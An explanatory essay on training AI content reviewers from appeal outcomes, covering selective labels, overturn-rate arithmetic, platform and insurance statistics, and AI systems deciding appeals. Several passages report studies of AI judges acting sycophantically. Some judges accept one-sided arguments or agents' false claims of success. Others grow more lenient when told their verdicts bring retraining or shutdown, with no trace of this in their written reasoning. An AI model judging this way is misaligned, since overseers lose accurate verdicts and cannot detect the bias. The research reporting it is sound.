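# Training AI reviewers on appeals when only the flagged party appeals

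## What an appeal records and what it leaves out

An AI reviewer is a model that decides whether to flag an item, which means acting against it, or pass it, which means letting it through. The item can be a social media post, a card payment, an insurance claim or a proposed code change. When the reviewer flags an item, the platform removes the post, for example, or the bank blocks the payment. Reviewers make mistakes, and most platforms give people some way to object. An appeal is a formal request to reconsider a decision. If whoever reconsiders the decision disagrees with the reviewer, the organisation reverses it. The organisation then has an example of a mistake and a better answer, which is obvious material for training the next version of the reviewer.

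Almost all appeals concern one kind of mistake, the removal of harmless posts, because people whose forbidden posts stayed up have every reason to keep quiet. A reviewer that learns from appeals can therefore learn a good deal about items it should have passed, but next to nothing about items it should have flagged.

### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

Typically, the model first estimates the probability that an item breaks the rules, and a separate step then compares that score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a post that scores 0.85 comes down and one that scores 0.75 stays up, even though the model rates both as probable violations. On Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system chooses whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to human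 reviewers.

Because of this division, an operator can make a reviewer stricter or more lenient without retraining. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more acceptable items, and a higher one does the reverse. Some operators use two thresholds. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at TikTok that accepts the model's answer when the probability of a violation is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. Human annotators label everything in between.

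Every decision then falls into one of four boxes:

| | The item violates the rules | The item is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | right flag | wrong flag (false positive) |
| **Pass** | miss (false negative) | right pass |

Whether a moderation decision counts as right or wrong depends on whose rules are applied. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) judges a removal by the platform's own policy, applied to the evidence available at the time. By that standard, a reviewer who leaves up a cruel post that the rules allow has decided correctly.

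Precision is the share of flags that are correct. An organisation can estimate it by having people re-check a random sample of flags, and Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes such a procedure that doesn't use appeals. Recall, the share of violating items that the reviewer flags, is harder to measure because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, it requires looking for violations among the items left up.

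### From a decided appeal to a training label

A model learns to score items from labelled examples, which are items paired with the answers it should have given. Training adjusts the model so that its scores better fit those labels. Suppose an AI reviewer mistakes a post about breast cancer for forbidden nudity and removes it. The author appeals, a human moderator restores the post, and the platform records it as "acceptable". At the next retraining, this example joins the training set and tends to lower the scores of similar posts. A failed appeal can also produce a label, because the moderator has confirmed the flag and the item can be added as "violating".

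Chen and colleagues report that TikTok already adds labels corrected on appeal to its training data, and uses their system's labels to train the smaller models that moderate the live platform. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a nine-billion-parameter model for labelling content, proposes a similar loop for later versions of the model, based on user appeals and moderator feedback.

If an operator feeds back only the reversals, appeals against flags supply only "acceptable" labels. Keeping the failed appeals as well gives it both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels, which changes what retraining does to the reviewer.

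The outcome of an appeal, whether it upholds or reverses the original decision, does not establish whether that decision was correct. The second review usually comes from the same organisation, with the same policy, training and tools as the first. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues treat a reversal as a concession by the platform rather than as external ground truth.

### Appeals, overrides and reporter appeals

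People object to reviewers' decisions in several ways, and the resulting records differ in value. According to *User Appeals*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for people who work in content moderation and related fields, the most common appeal comes from the person responsible for the penalised post or account. In a reporter appeal, which only some platforms allow, someone who reported an item asks for another review because the platform left it alone or did less than they expected. TSPA also describes "disagreement reports", which let a user mark a decision as wrong without any promise that someone will re-examine it. These reports require few resources from the platform, but they don't include a verdict on the original decision.

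A user can override a flag without anyone's permission. For example, a programmer can dismiss a comment from an AI code reviewer and carry on. The log records only the dismissal, and the programmer may have dismissed the comment because it was wrong or because a deadline left no time to act on it. Since no second judge reviewed the comment, an override is weaker evidence of a wrong flag than a successful appeal, although overrides are usually far more common.

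The ease of appealing also affects who appeals. TSPA notes that a single button marked "Appeal" brings in many more people, including many with little chance of success. A longer form deters some of them, but it also deters people who doubt that they can make a good case or that anyone will listen, and some of those people are in the right. The appeal probability, meaning the chance that a flagged party appeals, therefore depends partly on the form's design. It also differs between correct and incorrect flags, because people who break the rules deliberately and blatantly seldom appeal, except perhaps in protest.

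### Why misses are quiet

A missed violation produces a label through a complaint only if someone other than the author sees the item, recognises it as a violation, knows how to report it and thinks it worth the trouble. If the platform then leaves the item up, the same person must learn of that decision, know that they can contest it, and do so.

Durani, Koirala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 299 people for *Analysis of User Behaviour and Awareness of Meta's Content Moderation in India* and found that users dropped out at several steps between seeing an offensive post and asking for a review. At least a few times a month, 91.6% of respondents saw posts they considered hateful, harmful or otherwise offensive. Nearly all (93%) knew about the report button, but only 73.6% had ever used it. When asked why they left offensive posts unreported, 64.2% said they did not believe Meta would act. Half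 had noticed no notification about the outcome of their reports, and more than 60% did not know they could ask for a review of content they had reported. The sample is small. People who answer a questionnaire about content moderation also probably know more about it than the average user, so true awareness may be even lower.

Children often do nothing when they encounter harmful content. In 2025 tracking data from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, 47% of those who had encountered it ignored it or scrolled past, as charted in the Lisbon Council's *Children aged 11-17 Response to Exposure to Harmful Content*.

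Platforms have not always given people who flag something much of a way to appeal. Meyer and Pershan (2022) reviewed appeal procedures on four major platforms and found the most notable room for improvement in how platforms informed these people and let them contest inaction. Meta still has a report button and appeals as it hands more enforcement to AI, but its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes the appeal as a remedy for people whose own content or account Meta has acted against.

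Meta's *How technology detects violations* states that, for most kinds of violation, Meta's systems find more than 90% of the content it acts on before anyone reports it. This figure can make the problem look smaller than it is because it covers only content that Meta acted on. It excludes violations that the model passed and no user reported, so the percentage could be high whether the model misses few violations or users have given up reporting them.

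Outside social media, the injured party may never see the item. When an insurer pays an inflated claim, the claimant is satisfied, and many other customers each pay slightly more without ever finding out why. A flaw that a code reviewer lets through may hurt users who have never heard of the project. Card fraud is a partial exception because the cardholder can spot the charge.

### Selective labels and the meaning of silence

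Statisticians and computer scientists say that data of this sort have selective labels, meaning that the true answer is known only for cases that some earlier decision picked out. The standard example is bail, and it comes from *The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues that set out the difficulty for machine learning. A court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. A model that predicts well for released defendants may therefore predict badly for detained ones, and the court's records cannot show whether it does. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) observe in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that credit has the same structure, because a lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes.

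A model trained only on selected cases can do worse than chance on the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 a perfect ranking, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested ones. The researchers' explanation is that a patient with a normal-looking ECG gets the test only when something else, such as the symptoms, has alarmed the doctor. A normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease among tested patients, and a model can learn that association even though it doesn't hold for everyone else. The scores are harder to compare because the outcome measured was a procedure to restore blood flow for tested patients and serious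 cardiac events within 30 days for untested ones. But models trained on forms of the disease that do show on an ECG still reached 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients, so the different outcomes are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Appeals can cause the same problem. The author of a post often knows something the post does not show, such as that an apparent threat is a line from a film, and that knowledge affects whether they appeal. Posts with alarming words may therefore be innocent more often among appealed posts than among flagged posts in general.

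Appeal records also go through two stages of selection, whereas the bail example has only one. The reviewer must first flag a case, and the flagged party must then decide to appeal. Some flags never reach the second stage because the platform doesn't allow appeals against them. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing the share of removals that people can appeal, as a guide to how many removals will have no appeal.

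An operator shouldn't treat the lack of an appeal as agreement, as US health insurance shows. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, counts about 85 million denied claims for care within insurers' own networks on the federal insurance marketplace. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, roughly 0.3%, and insurers upheld about two-thirds of the denials they reconsidered. Some patients who didn't appeal may not have known they could. In a 2023 KFF survey, 51% of consumers were unsure whether they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and another 9% believed they had none.

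Silence after a flag can mean agreement, ignorance or resignation. It can also mean the person solved the problem another way. KFF notes that a patient's care may be paid for through a new claim while the old denial stays on record. An operator who labels every uncontested flag "violating" loses these distinctions in the training data.

### A reviewer with 100,000 items

An invented example lets us count the gaps. A reviewer handles 100,000 items, of which 5,000 are violations. It flags 5,000 items, 4,500 rightly and 500 wrongly, and misses the remaining 500 violations, so its precision and recall are both 90%. Appeals come from 60% of the wrongly flagged parties and 10% of the rightly flagged ones. The people who decide the appeals err 10% of the time, whether the flag was right or wrong. Nobody appeals when an item passes.

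| Outcome | Items | Appeals | Reversed | Upheld | No appeal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right flag | 4,500 | 450 | 45 | 405 | 4,050 |
| Wrong flag | 500 | 300 | 270 | 30 | 200 |
| Miss | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Right pass | 94,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94,500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 750 | 315 | 435 | 99,250 |

The precision is realistic for a large platform. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The appeal probabilities are fairly generous assumptions. Together they mean that 15% of flagged parties appeal, about fifty times the rate among the denied insurance claims.

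The appeals produce labels for only 750 items, and 75 of those labels are wrong. Of the 315 reversals, 45 restore violating items and label them acceptable. Of the 435 upheld flags, 30 are on acceptable items. Another 200 wrongly flagged parties never appealed. The overturn rate, which is the share of appeals that end in reversal, is 42%, but only 10% of all flags were wrong, so it is a poor direct measure of the reviewer's errors.

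The reviewer made 500 wrong flags and 500 misses. The appeal record correctly identifies 270 of the wrong flags and none of the misses. If every wrongly flagged party appealed and the people deciding never erred, the operator would find all 500 wrong flags but would still have no label for any of the misses.

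## Estimating a reviewer's errors from its appeals

In the invented example, 42% of appeals succeed although only 10% of the flags are wrong. Most of the gap arises because wrongly flagged parties appeal six times as often as correctly flagged ones, so they bring 300 of the 750 appeals, or 40%. The success rate is two percentage points higher than that because the people deciding the appeals wrongly reverse 45 flags and wrongly uphold only 30.

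### The formula

Five quantities fix the overturn rate.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---:|
| *w* | share of flags that are wrong | 0.10 |
| *p* | chance that a wrongly flagged party appeals | 0.60 |
| *q* | chance that a rightly flagged party appeals | 0.10 |
| *u* | chance that the decider upholds a wrong flag | 0.10 |
| *v* | chance that the decider reverses a right flag | 0.10 |

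The first step is to find *s*, the share of appeals that concern wrong flags:

*s* = *wp* / (*wp* + (1 − *w*)*q*) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40

Deciders reverse most of these appeals and, by mistake, a few of the others:

overturn rate = *s*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *s*)*v* = 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42

The overturn rate depends on the appeal probabilities only through their ratio, *p*/*q*. If both double, the organisation has twice as many appeals to decide but the same overturn rate.

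To estimate the share of wrong flags from an overturn rate, an operator needs the deciders' error rates and this ratio. The operator can measure the error rates by having a second, more careful panel review decided appeals. The ratio is harder to measure because the appeal records contain no verdict on people who didn't appeal. The next table shows how much the estimate depends on the ratio when the deciders' error rates are held at 10%.

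| Wrongly flagged parties appeal ... as often as rightly flagged ones | Share of flags that are wrong, if the overturn rate is 42% | Overturn rate, if 10% of flags are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| half | 57% | 14% |
| just | 40% | 18% |
| 2 times | 25% | 25% |
| 6 times | 10% | 42% |
| 10 times | 6% | 52% |

The overturn rate also depends on how an organisation decides appeals. Meta's *Appealed content* (2022) describes a procedure in which a post stays down if the first reviewer agrees with the removal, but goes to a second reviewer, whose decision is final, if the first disagrees. Suppose each reviewer errs 10% of the time, independently of the other. A rightly removed post is then restored only if both err (1% of the time), while a wrongly removed post stays down 19% of the time. The overturn rate in the example drops from 42% to 33%, although the AI reviewer and the people appealing have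 not changed.

### Bounds when the appeal probabilities are unknown

Suppose an operator knows nothing about who appeals but trusts the deciders completely. Then the 315 reversed flags were wrong and the 435 upheld flags were right. The other 4,250 of the 5,000 flags were never appealed. If all of those were right, 315 flags were wrong in total, or 6.3%. If all of them were wrong, the total is 4,565, or 91.3%. The appeal record is compatible with any error rate in between.

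The width of this range, 85 percentage points, is the share of flags that nobody appealed. More accurate decisions on the appeals hardly help. If the operator learns that the deciders err 10% of the time and corrects for it, the range becomes 6% to 91%, which is still 85 points wide.

It is often reasonable to assume that wrongly flagged parties are at least as likely to appeal as rightly flagged ones. Wrong flags are then at least as common among appeals as among all flags, so with perfect deciders the overturn rate is an upper limit on the share of all flags that are wrong. This assumption narrows the range much further, to between 6.3% and 42%.

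That ceiling can fail in two ways. If spammers appeal every removal automatically, rightly flagged parties could be more likely to appeal than wrongly flagged ones. Deciders could also uphold nearly every flag. If half of all flags were wrong, everyone were equally likely to appeal, and deciders reversed only a tenth of the wrong flags and none of the right ones, the overturn rate would be just 5%.

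### Misses are not in the formula

None of the five quantities involves an item the reviewer passed. If the example had 4,500 misses instead of 500, recall would fall from 90% to 50%, but the overturn rate would still be 42%.

This makes the overturn rate a dangerous target. Suppose the operator raises the threshold so that the reviewer flags only the more obvious cases: 3,000 violations and 100 acceptable items. Only 3.2% of flags are now wrong, and if people appeal as before, the overturn rate falls from 42% to 23%. Precision has improved, but misses have risen from 500 to 2,000 and recall has dropped to 60%. A manager watching the overturn rate would see only a large improvement, because appeal statistics don't include misses.

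### How a longer form changes who appeals

A field experiment on Reddit shows how easily the ratio *p*/*q* can change. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) studied people whom volunteer moderators had banned from r/pics, a picture-sharing community with more than 29 million members. Over four months in 2022, 880 banned users appealed. The researchers randomly assigned 438 to the usual process, in which a message goes straight to the moderators. For the other 442, a bot hid the message until the user completed a form. The form asked users to describe the rule they had broken, explain their behaviour and choose which of five sample comments the community should allow.

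The form took a median of just under five minutes, and 70% of users never finished it. Moderators granted 48 appeals under the usual process (11% of those they saw) and 42 with the form (32%). Users were assigned to the two groups at random, yet treating these percentages as error rates would imply that bans in the form group were wrong about three times as often.

The users who gave up differed systematically from those who finished. Among users whose first message an automated classifier rated as toxic, 8.7% completed the form, compared with 32.7% of the others. Atreja and colleagues also trained a model on 6,543 older appeals to predict from the first message whether an appeal would succeed. When the predicted chance of success was ten percentage points higher, the odds of finishing were 40% higher.

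The form would have multiplied *p*/*q* by nearly four if every granted appeal came from a wrong ban and all other appeals came from right ones. The same change in the invented example would raise the overturn rate from 42% to 68%. But r/pics moderators also grant appeals to people who broke the rules and seem to have learnt from it, so some of the 90 successful appeals forgave a rule-breaker rather than corrected a mistake. The form also gave moderators more information, which may have changed their decisions.

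The experiment also doesn't show that the form is harmless to people with good cases. The drop from 48 successful appeals to 42 could easily be chance, but the data are also consistent with a much larger loss. A rough 95% interval runs from slightly more successful appeals with the form to about half as many.

### Meta's precision and European reversal rates

Meta publishes a direct estimate of its wrong removals, which can be compared with its overturn rates. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put worldwide precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The 91% and 92% mentioned earlier are Meta's averages for the end of the first half of 2026. Roughly one removal in ten was therefore wrong, and Instagram's precision improved over the period.

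The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users the right to contest a platform's decision to remove, restrict or hide their content or suspend their account. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own procedures since the law began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them.

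Until recently, services were hard to compare because platforms reported in different formats and over different periods. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* dates the first reports in a common format to February 2026, and most large platforms published another round in August. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the platforms' figures for the second half of 2025. Services that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and wholly or partly reversed the original decision in 39.1% of them.

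In this compilation, the rates for Meta's two platforms are about 30% and 40%, three or four times the share of removals that Meta found to be wrong. The formula can explain this gap with fairly plausible assumptions. If the deciders made no mistakes, wrongly flagged users would have to be roughly three to six times as likely to appeal as rightly flagged ones.

That multiple is only a rough guide. Meta's precision figures are worldwide and for removed content, and the one closest in date covers a single quarter. The reversal rates cover six months in the EU, include complaints about accounts and lesser restrictions, and count partial reversals. European users may also appeal differently, or the reviewer may be more or less accurate in their languages.

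Reversal rates vary widely across services. YouTube reversed 9.6% of contested decisions and Snapchat 11.8%, compared with 46.2% at TikTok, 67.1% at Amazon, 90.3% at Google Shopping and 93.5% at the clothing marketplace SHEIN. These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the services' accuracy. YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months, and hopeless appeals lower the reversal rate however many flags are wrong. Marketplace sellers may appeal mainly when they have a document that settles the matter, or may win by correcting the listing. Google Shopping may also make many mistakes, and the reversal rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

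The DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. If a platform estimates these from a random sample, the estimate does not depend on who complains. Maynard therefore seems too generous in calling the reversal rate "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate."

Users whose complaints a platform rejects can take the dispute to an independent body, where the selection is even more extreme. According to the European Commission, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Maynard's compilation puts the figure for all very large platforms in the second half at 85.5%. But that is 6,641 cases, compared with about 27.6 million complaints that the platforms rejected in the same period.

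Meta warns against treating the number of appeals as a measure of accuracy, because a spam attack leads to more removals and hence more appeals even when the error rate is unchanged. Dividing one quarter's restored posts by the same quarter's appeals doesn't give the share of appeals that succeeded, because some of those posts were appealed in the previous quarter.

### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

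The best-known misreading of an overturn rate is probably in an American lawsuit over Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. Medicare is the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth, the largest US insurer, owns naviHealth, which developed an algorithm called nH Predict. The algorithm compares a patient with six million others to predict how much nursing or rehabilitation the patient will need after leaving hospital.

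In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, accused UnitedHealth of using a model called nH Predict to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. They alleged that the company knows the model "has a 90% error rate." They support this number later in the complaint by alleging that over 90% of denials "are reversed" by the insurer on appeal or by federal administrative judges. They make this allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but cannot yet prove it.

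So the 90% is based only on appealed denials. According to the same complaint, policyholders appeal roughly 0.2% of denials. If that is right, appeals can have reversed at most 0.2% of all denials, far below 90%. The 0.2% comes from KFF's data on a different population, plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace.

The plaintiffs repeated the claim in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) and added that appeals reverse over 80% of prior authorisation denials. According to JD Supra, UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, replied that the tool only informs families and caregivers about the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. The parties were still in court in August 2026, when the plaintiffs filed a *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

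Better data come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General on requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials across 19 insurers, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials. The overturn rate was 97% for denials issued by naviHealth. These figures cover admission decisions and do not isolate the ones in which nH Predict played a part. The inspectors called the overturn rate "extremely high" but concluded only that "some" patients had been denied necessary care, and that the unappealed denials were a cause for concern.

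The table supports their caution. It applies the earlier bounds to these figures, again as if every appeal had been decided correctly. The two rows for all advance authorisations use data from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
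|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Figures in the 2023 complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All advance authorisations, 2019 | 7.5% | over 80% | about 6% | about 98.5% |
| All advance authorisations, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

The complaint's numbers alone are therefore consistent with a true error rate of 90% and with one of 1%. The nursing figures are more damaging to the insurers, because they imply that at least a sixth of the denials were wrong.

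*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) checked denials directly, using a random sample of 250 that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Coding experts examined the files, and physicians judged medical necessity where that was in question. The report estimated that 13% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, more than 80% of appealed denials were overturned.

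If both figures are right and the insurers decided every appeal correctly, about 46% of wrongly denied patients appealed, compared with fewer than 2% of rightly denied ones. The real contrast may be smaller. KFF points out that a reversal can mean the original request lacked a required document, so the insurer may have been right both to refuse it at first and to approve it later. The inspectors could judge only the records that insurers gave them, and their sample covered one week. But these problems would have to be very large to explain most of the gap between 13% and 80%.

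## Deciding appeals so that the outcomes can serve as labels

The calculations so far assumed that the people who decide appeals err 10% of the time, whether the flag was right or wrong. The real error rate depends on how hard the cases are and whose arguments the decider hears. If an operator trains on the outcomes, every wrong decision becomes a wrong label. The table starts from the invented example, with 300 appeals against wrong flags and 450 against right ones, and changes one assumption at a time.

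| Assumption | Wrong "acceptable" labels (from reversals) | Wrong "violating" labels (from upheld flags) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deciders err 10% of the time | 45 of 315 (14%) | 30 of 435 (7%) |
| Deciders err 20% of the time | 90 of 330 (27%) | 60 of 420 (14%) |
| Deciders reverse 20% of right flags | 90 of 360 (25%) | 30 of 390 (8%) |
| Deciders uphold 50% of wrong flags | 45 of 195 (23%) | 150 of 555 (27%) |
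| Rightly flagged parties appeal three times as often | 135 of 405 (33%) | 30 of 1,245 (2%) |

Deciders who are too lenient mainly spoil the "acceptable" labels. Deciders who tend to side with the AI reviewer spoil both kinds.

### Appealed cases are harder than average

*E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (Tsurel, Doron and colleagues, 2020) used 72,023 eBay disputes from 2010 to 2019 to build a model that predicts whether a human arbitrator will rule for the buyer or the seller. The model's prediction matched the ruling in 96% of disputes without an appeal, 88% of those with one appeal and 80% of those with two, which gives some idea of how much harder contested cases are.

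The exact levels are doubtful because they imply an overall accuracy of about 92%, while the paper's overall figure is 86% or 87%. The reason for the decline is also unclear. The researchers treated the arbitrator's ruling as the truth, so accuracy could have fallen because the model predicted worse or because the rulings became less consistent. In many of the appealed disputes that the model got wrong, a second arbitrator had reversed the first, sometimes after seeing new information. Either explanation would be a problem for anyone who wants to use the rulings as labels.

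Current models also struggle with cases that divide people. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Three people had independently labelled each of the 1,019 recorded attempts. On a subset of 284 hard attempts, most of which the annotators had disagreed on, the models were right 52% of the time on average, and the best was right less than 70% of the time.

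An operator therefore has to measure a decider's error rate on a sample of appeals rather than reuse the rate from routine moderation.

### Hearing only the appellant

In most appeals, the flagged party explains why the flag was wrong and nobody argues that it was right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how a one-sided hearing affects AI judges. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one version, the judge heard only the solver. In the other, a critic also examined the solution and said whether it agreed, and then both sides made two rounds of speeches. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check.

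The researchers tried five pairings of strong model and judge, and the critic helped in three. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same. One-sided advocacy had made the judges more likely to agree with the solver whether or not the solver was right.

Accepting a wrong solution corresponds to reversing a right flag. If one-sided hearings lead deciders to reverse 20% of right flags, as in the third row of the table, an improvement of the size that Elasky and colleagues found would cut the wrong "acceptable" labels from 90 to between 45 and 57.

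In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference and was no better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less for themselves after hearing a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts from the pairing of two gpt-oss models, OpenAI's open-weight family, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases when it heard only the solver, but in 16% to 31% when it also heard the critic. An opponent can thus make a hearing worse in one respect, by giving the decider another opinion to rely on.

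Barring the appellant from arguing would be the wrong remedy. On the logic puzzles, the solver's explanations helped judges recognise correct solutions, although they also led judges to accept more wrong ones. One judge, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, was too strict when it saw a solution without any argument. The biggest change in its verdicts after a debate was that it accepted more correct solutions.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over from programs, which either pass their tests or fail, to appeals, where no test settles whether a post is hateful. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether a critic helps with questions of that kind. They also had only five pairings, so their explanation of why two of them failed is plausible but not established.

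Sun and colleagues found a similar bias in their 27 judges. The judges' typical mistake was to accept an agent's claim that it had finished a task it had failed, and they relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. An appellant's statement is also one party's account, and an appellant has more reason than an agent to slant it.

### Rebuttals and consequences

Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. Researchers treat this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. An appeal conducted by chat gives the appellant many chances to object.

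Long arguments seem to matter less when both sides take part. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge's verdict after the opening statements matched its verdict after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. But Elasky and colleagues did not test a judge facing one persistent, unopposed party, which is closer to an appeal by chat. Until an operator has tested its own model this way, accepting one written statement per appeal is probably safer than letting the appellant keep arguing.

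Appellants also tend to explain how the decision will hurt them, and information about consequences can change a model's verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label 1,520 AI-written responses as safe or unsafe. Each model judged every response four times, under different instructions. One version mentioned no consequences. Each of the other three added a sentence about what the scores would mean for the AI system that wrote the responses. Low scores would lead to retraining in the first and permanent shutdown in the second, and high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users in the third.

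The effects were largest for subtly harmful responses. The table gives the share that each judge called unsafe on HarmBench, one of the three sets of test prompts.

| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 31.4% |

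The biggest drop in the share of unsafe verdicts was from 33.1% to 23.3%, or about 15 of 150 responses. It came with the promise of deployment, which should have made a judge that cared about the outcome stricter, so the judges don't seem to have reasoned their way to leniency. The share fell or stayed the same in 58 of 72 comparisons, but this somewhat overstates the pattern because it includes cases in which nothing changed.

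The judges also called fewer acceptable responses unsafe. For Qwen2.5-72B, the share fell from 10.0% to 7.3% under all three consequences. The added sentence therefore acted somewhat like a higher threshold for calling a response unsafe.

Reading the judge's reasoning would not have revealed the problem. Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments for words about the consequences and found none. A keyword search can miss a paraphrase, but an operator would still do better to run the same cases with and without the information about the consequences and compare the verdicts than to rely on the written reasoning.

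The experiment concerned the fate of an AI model, which the judge's instructions described. It is reasonable to guess that an appellant's plea about a lost livelihood has the same effect on a judge, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. The precaution takes little effort in any case. One decider can settle whether the item broke the rule without reading about the consequences, and another can then consider those consequences when choosing the penalty.

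### Insincere appellants

Some appellants know that the flag was right. The nearest example in the eBay data is a buyer who ordered a phone, said the box arrived empty and sent photographs. The arbitrator refused the refund after finding that the buyer had eight open cases about empty boxes, all for similar items. A decider who saw only this purchase would have had little reason to doubt the buyer's claim.

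Mail filters face a more organised form of the problem. Many learn from users who mark messages in the spam folder as "not spam", and spammers who control enough accounts can do this for their own mail. Nobody reviews these reports one by one, so the mail provider has to assess the accounts that send them, for example by giving less weight to new accounts or to groups of accounts that always mark messages the same way.

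Many insincere appeals make the labels less accurate even if the deciders remain as accurate as before. In the last row of the first table, rightly flagged parties appeal three times as often. Deciders still reverse only 10% of the correct flags they review, but a third of the "acceptable" labels are now wrong, up from 14%. A fraudster also gains twice from each mistaken reversal, because the item is restored and the label then trains the next version of the reviewer to accept such items.

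### AI systems that decide appeals

Meta's statements differ on who decides appeals against disabled accounts. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its enforcement, but promised that people would keep "a key role" in these appeals. On its page about the transition, Meta goes further and states that expert teams make the final decision.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, relays a New York Times report about a couple who taught English to nearly a million followers and lost their accounts over alleged fraud. They appealed, and a week later received what Constantin describes as an automated rejection, which included the sentence "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. When the newspaper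 asked about five accounts, Meta said its older tools had banned them, but that doesn't show whether a person or software decided the appeals.

AI has taken over much of the other reviewing. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June. The goal for some kinds of violation was 90% or more by the end of the year. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees have told the Guardian that wrong removals are now harder to correct.

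Meta responds to such criticism by saying that its new models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. If human reviewers err 10% of the time, 13% fewer mistakes means an error rate of 8.7%. That figure is an average across all enforcement, so it is weak evidence of how the models would do on appeals, which are harder. If the same model, or a closely related one, both flags an item and decides the appeal, it is likely to repeat its own mistakes, as in the fourth row of the first table, where more than a quarter of the "violating" labels are wrong. Training on those labels would teach the reviewer to keep making the same errors.

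Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, has "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans. In a decision on a disabled Instagram account, the Board called for appeals that let users give written reasons and that prioritise human review in edge cases.

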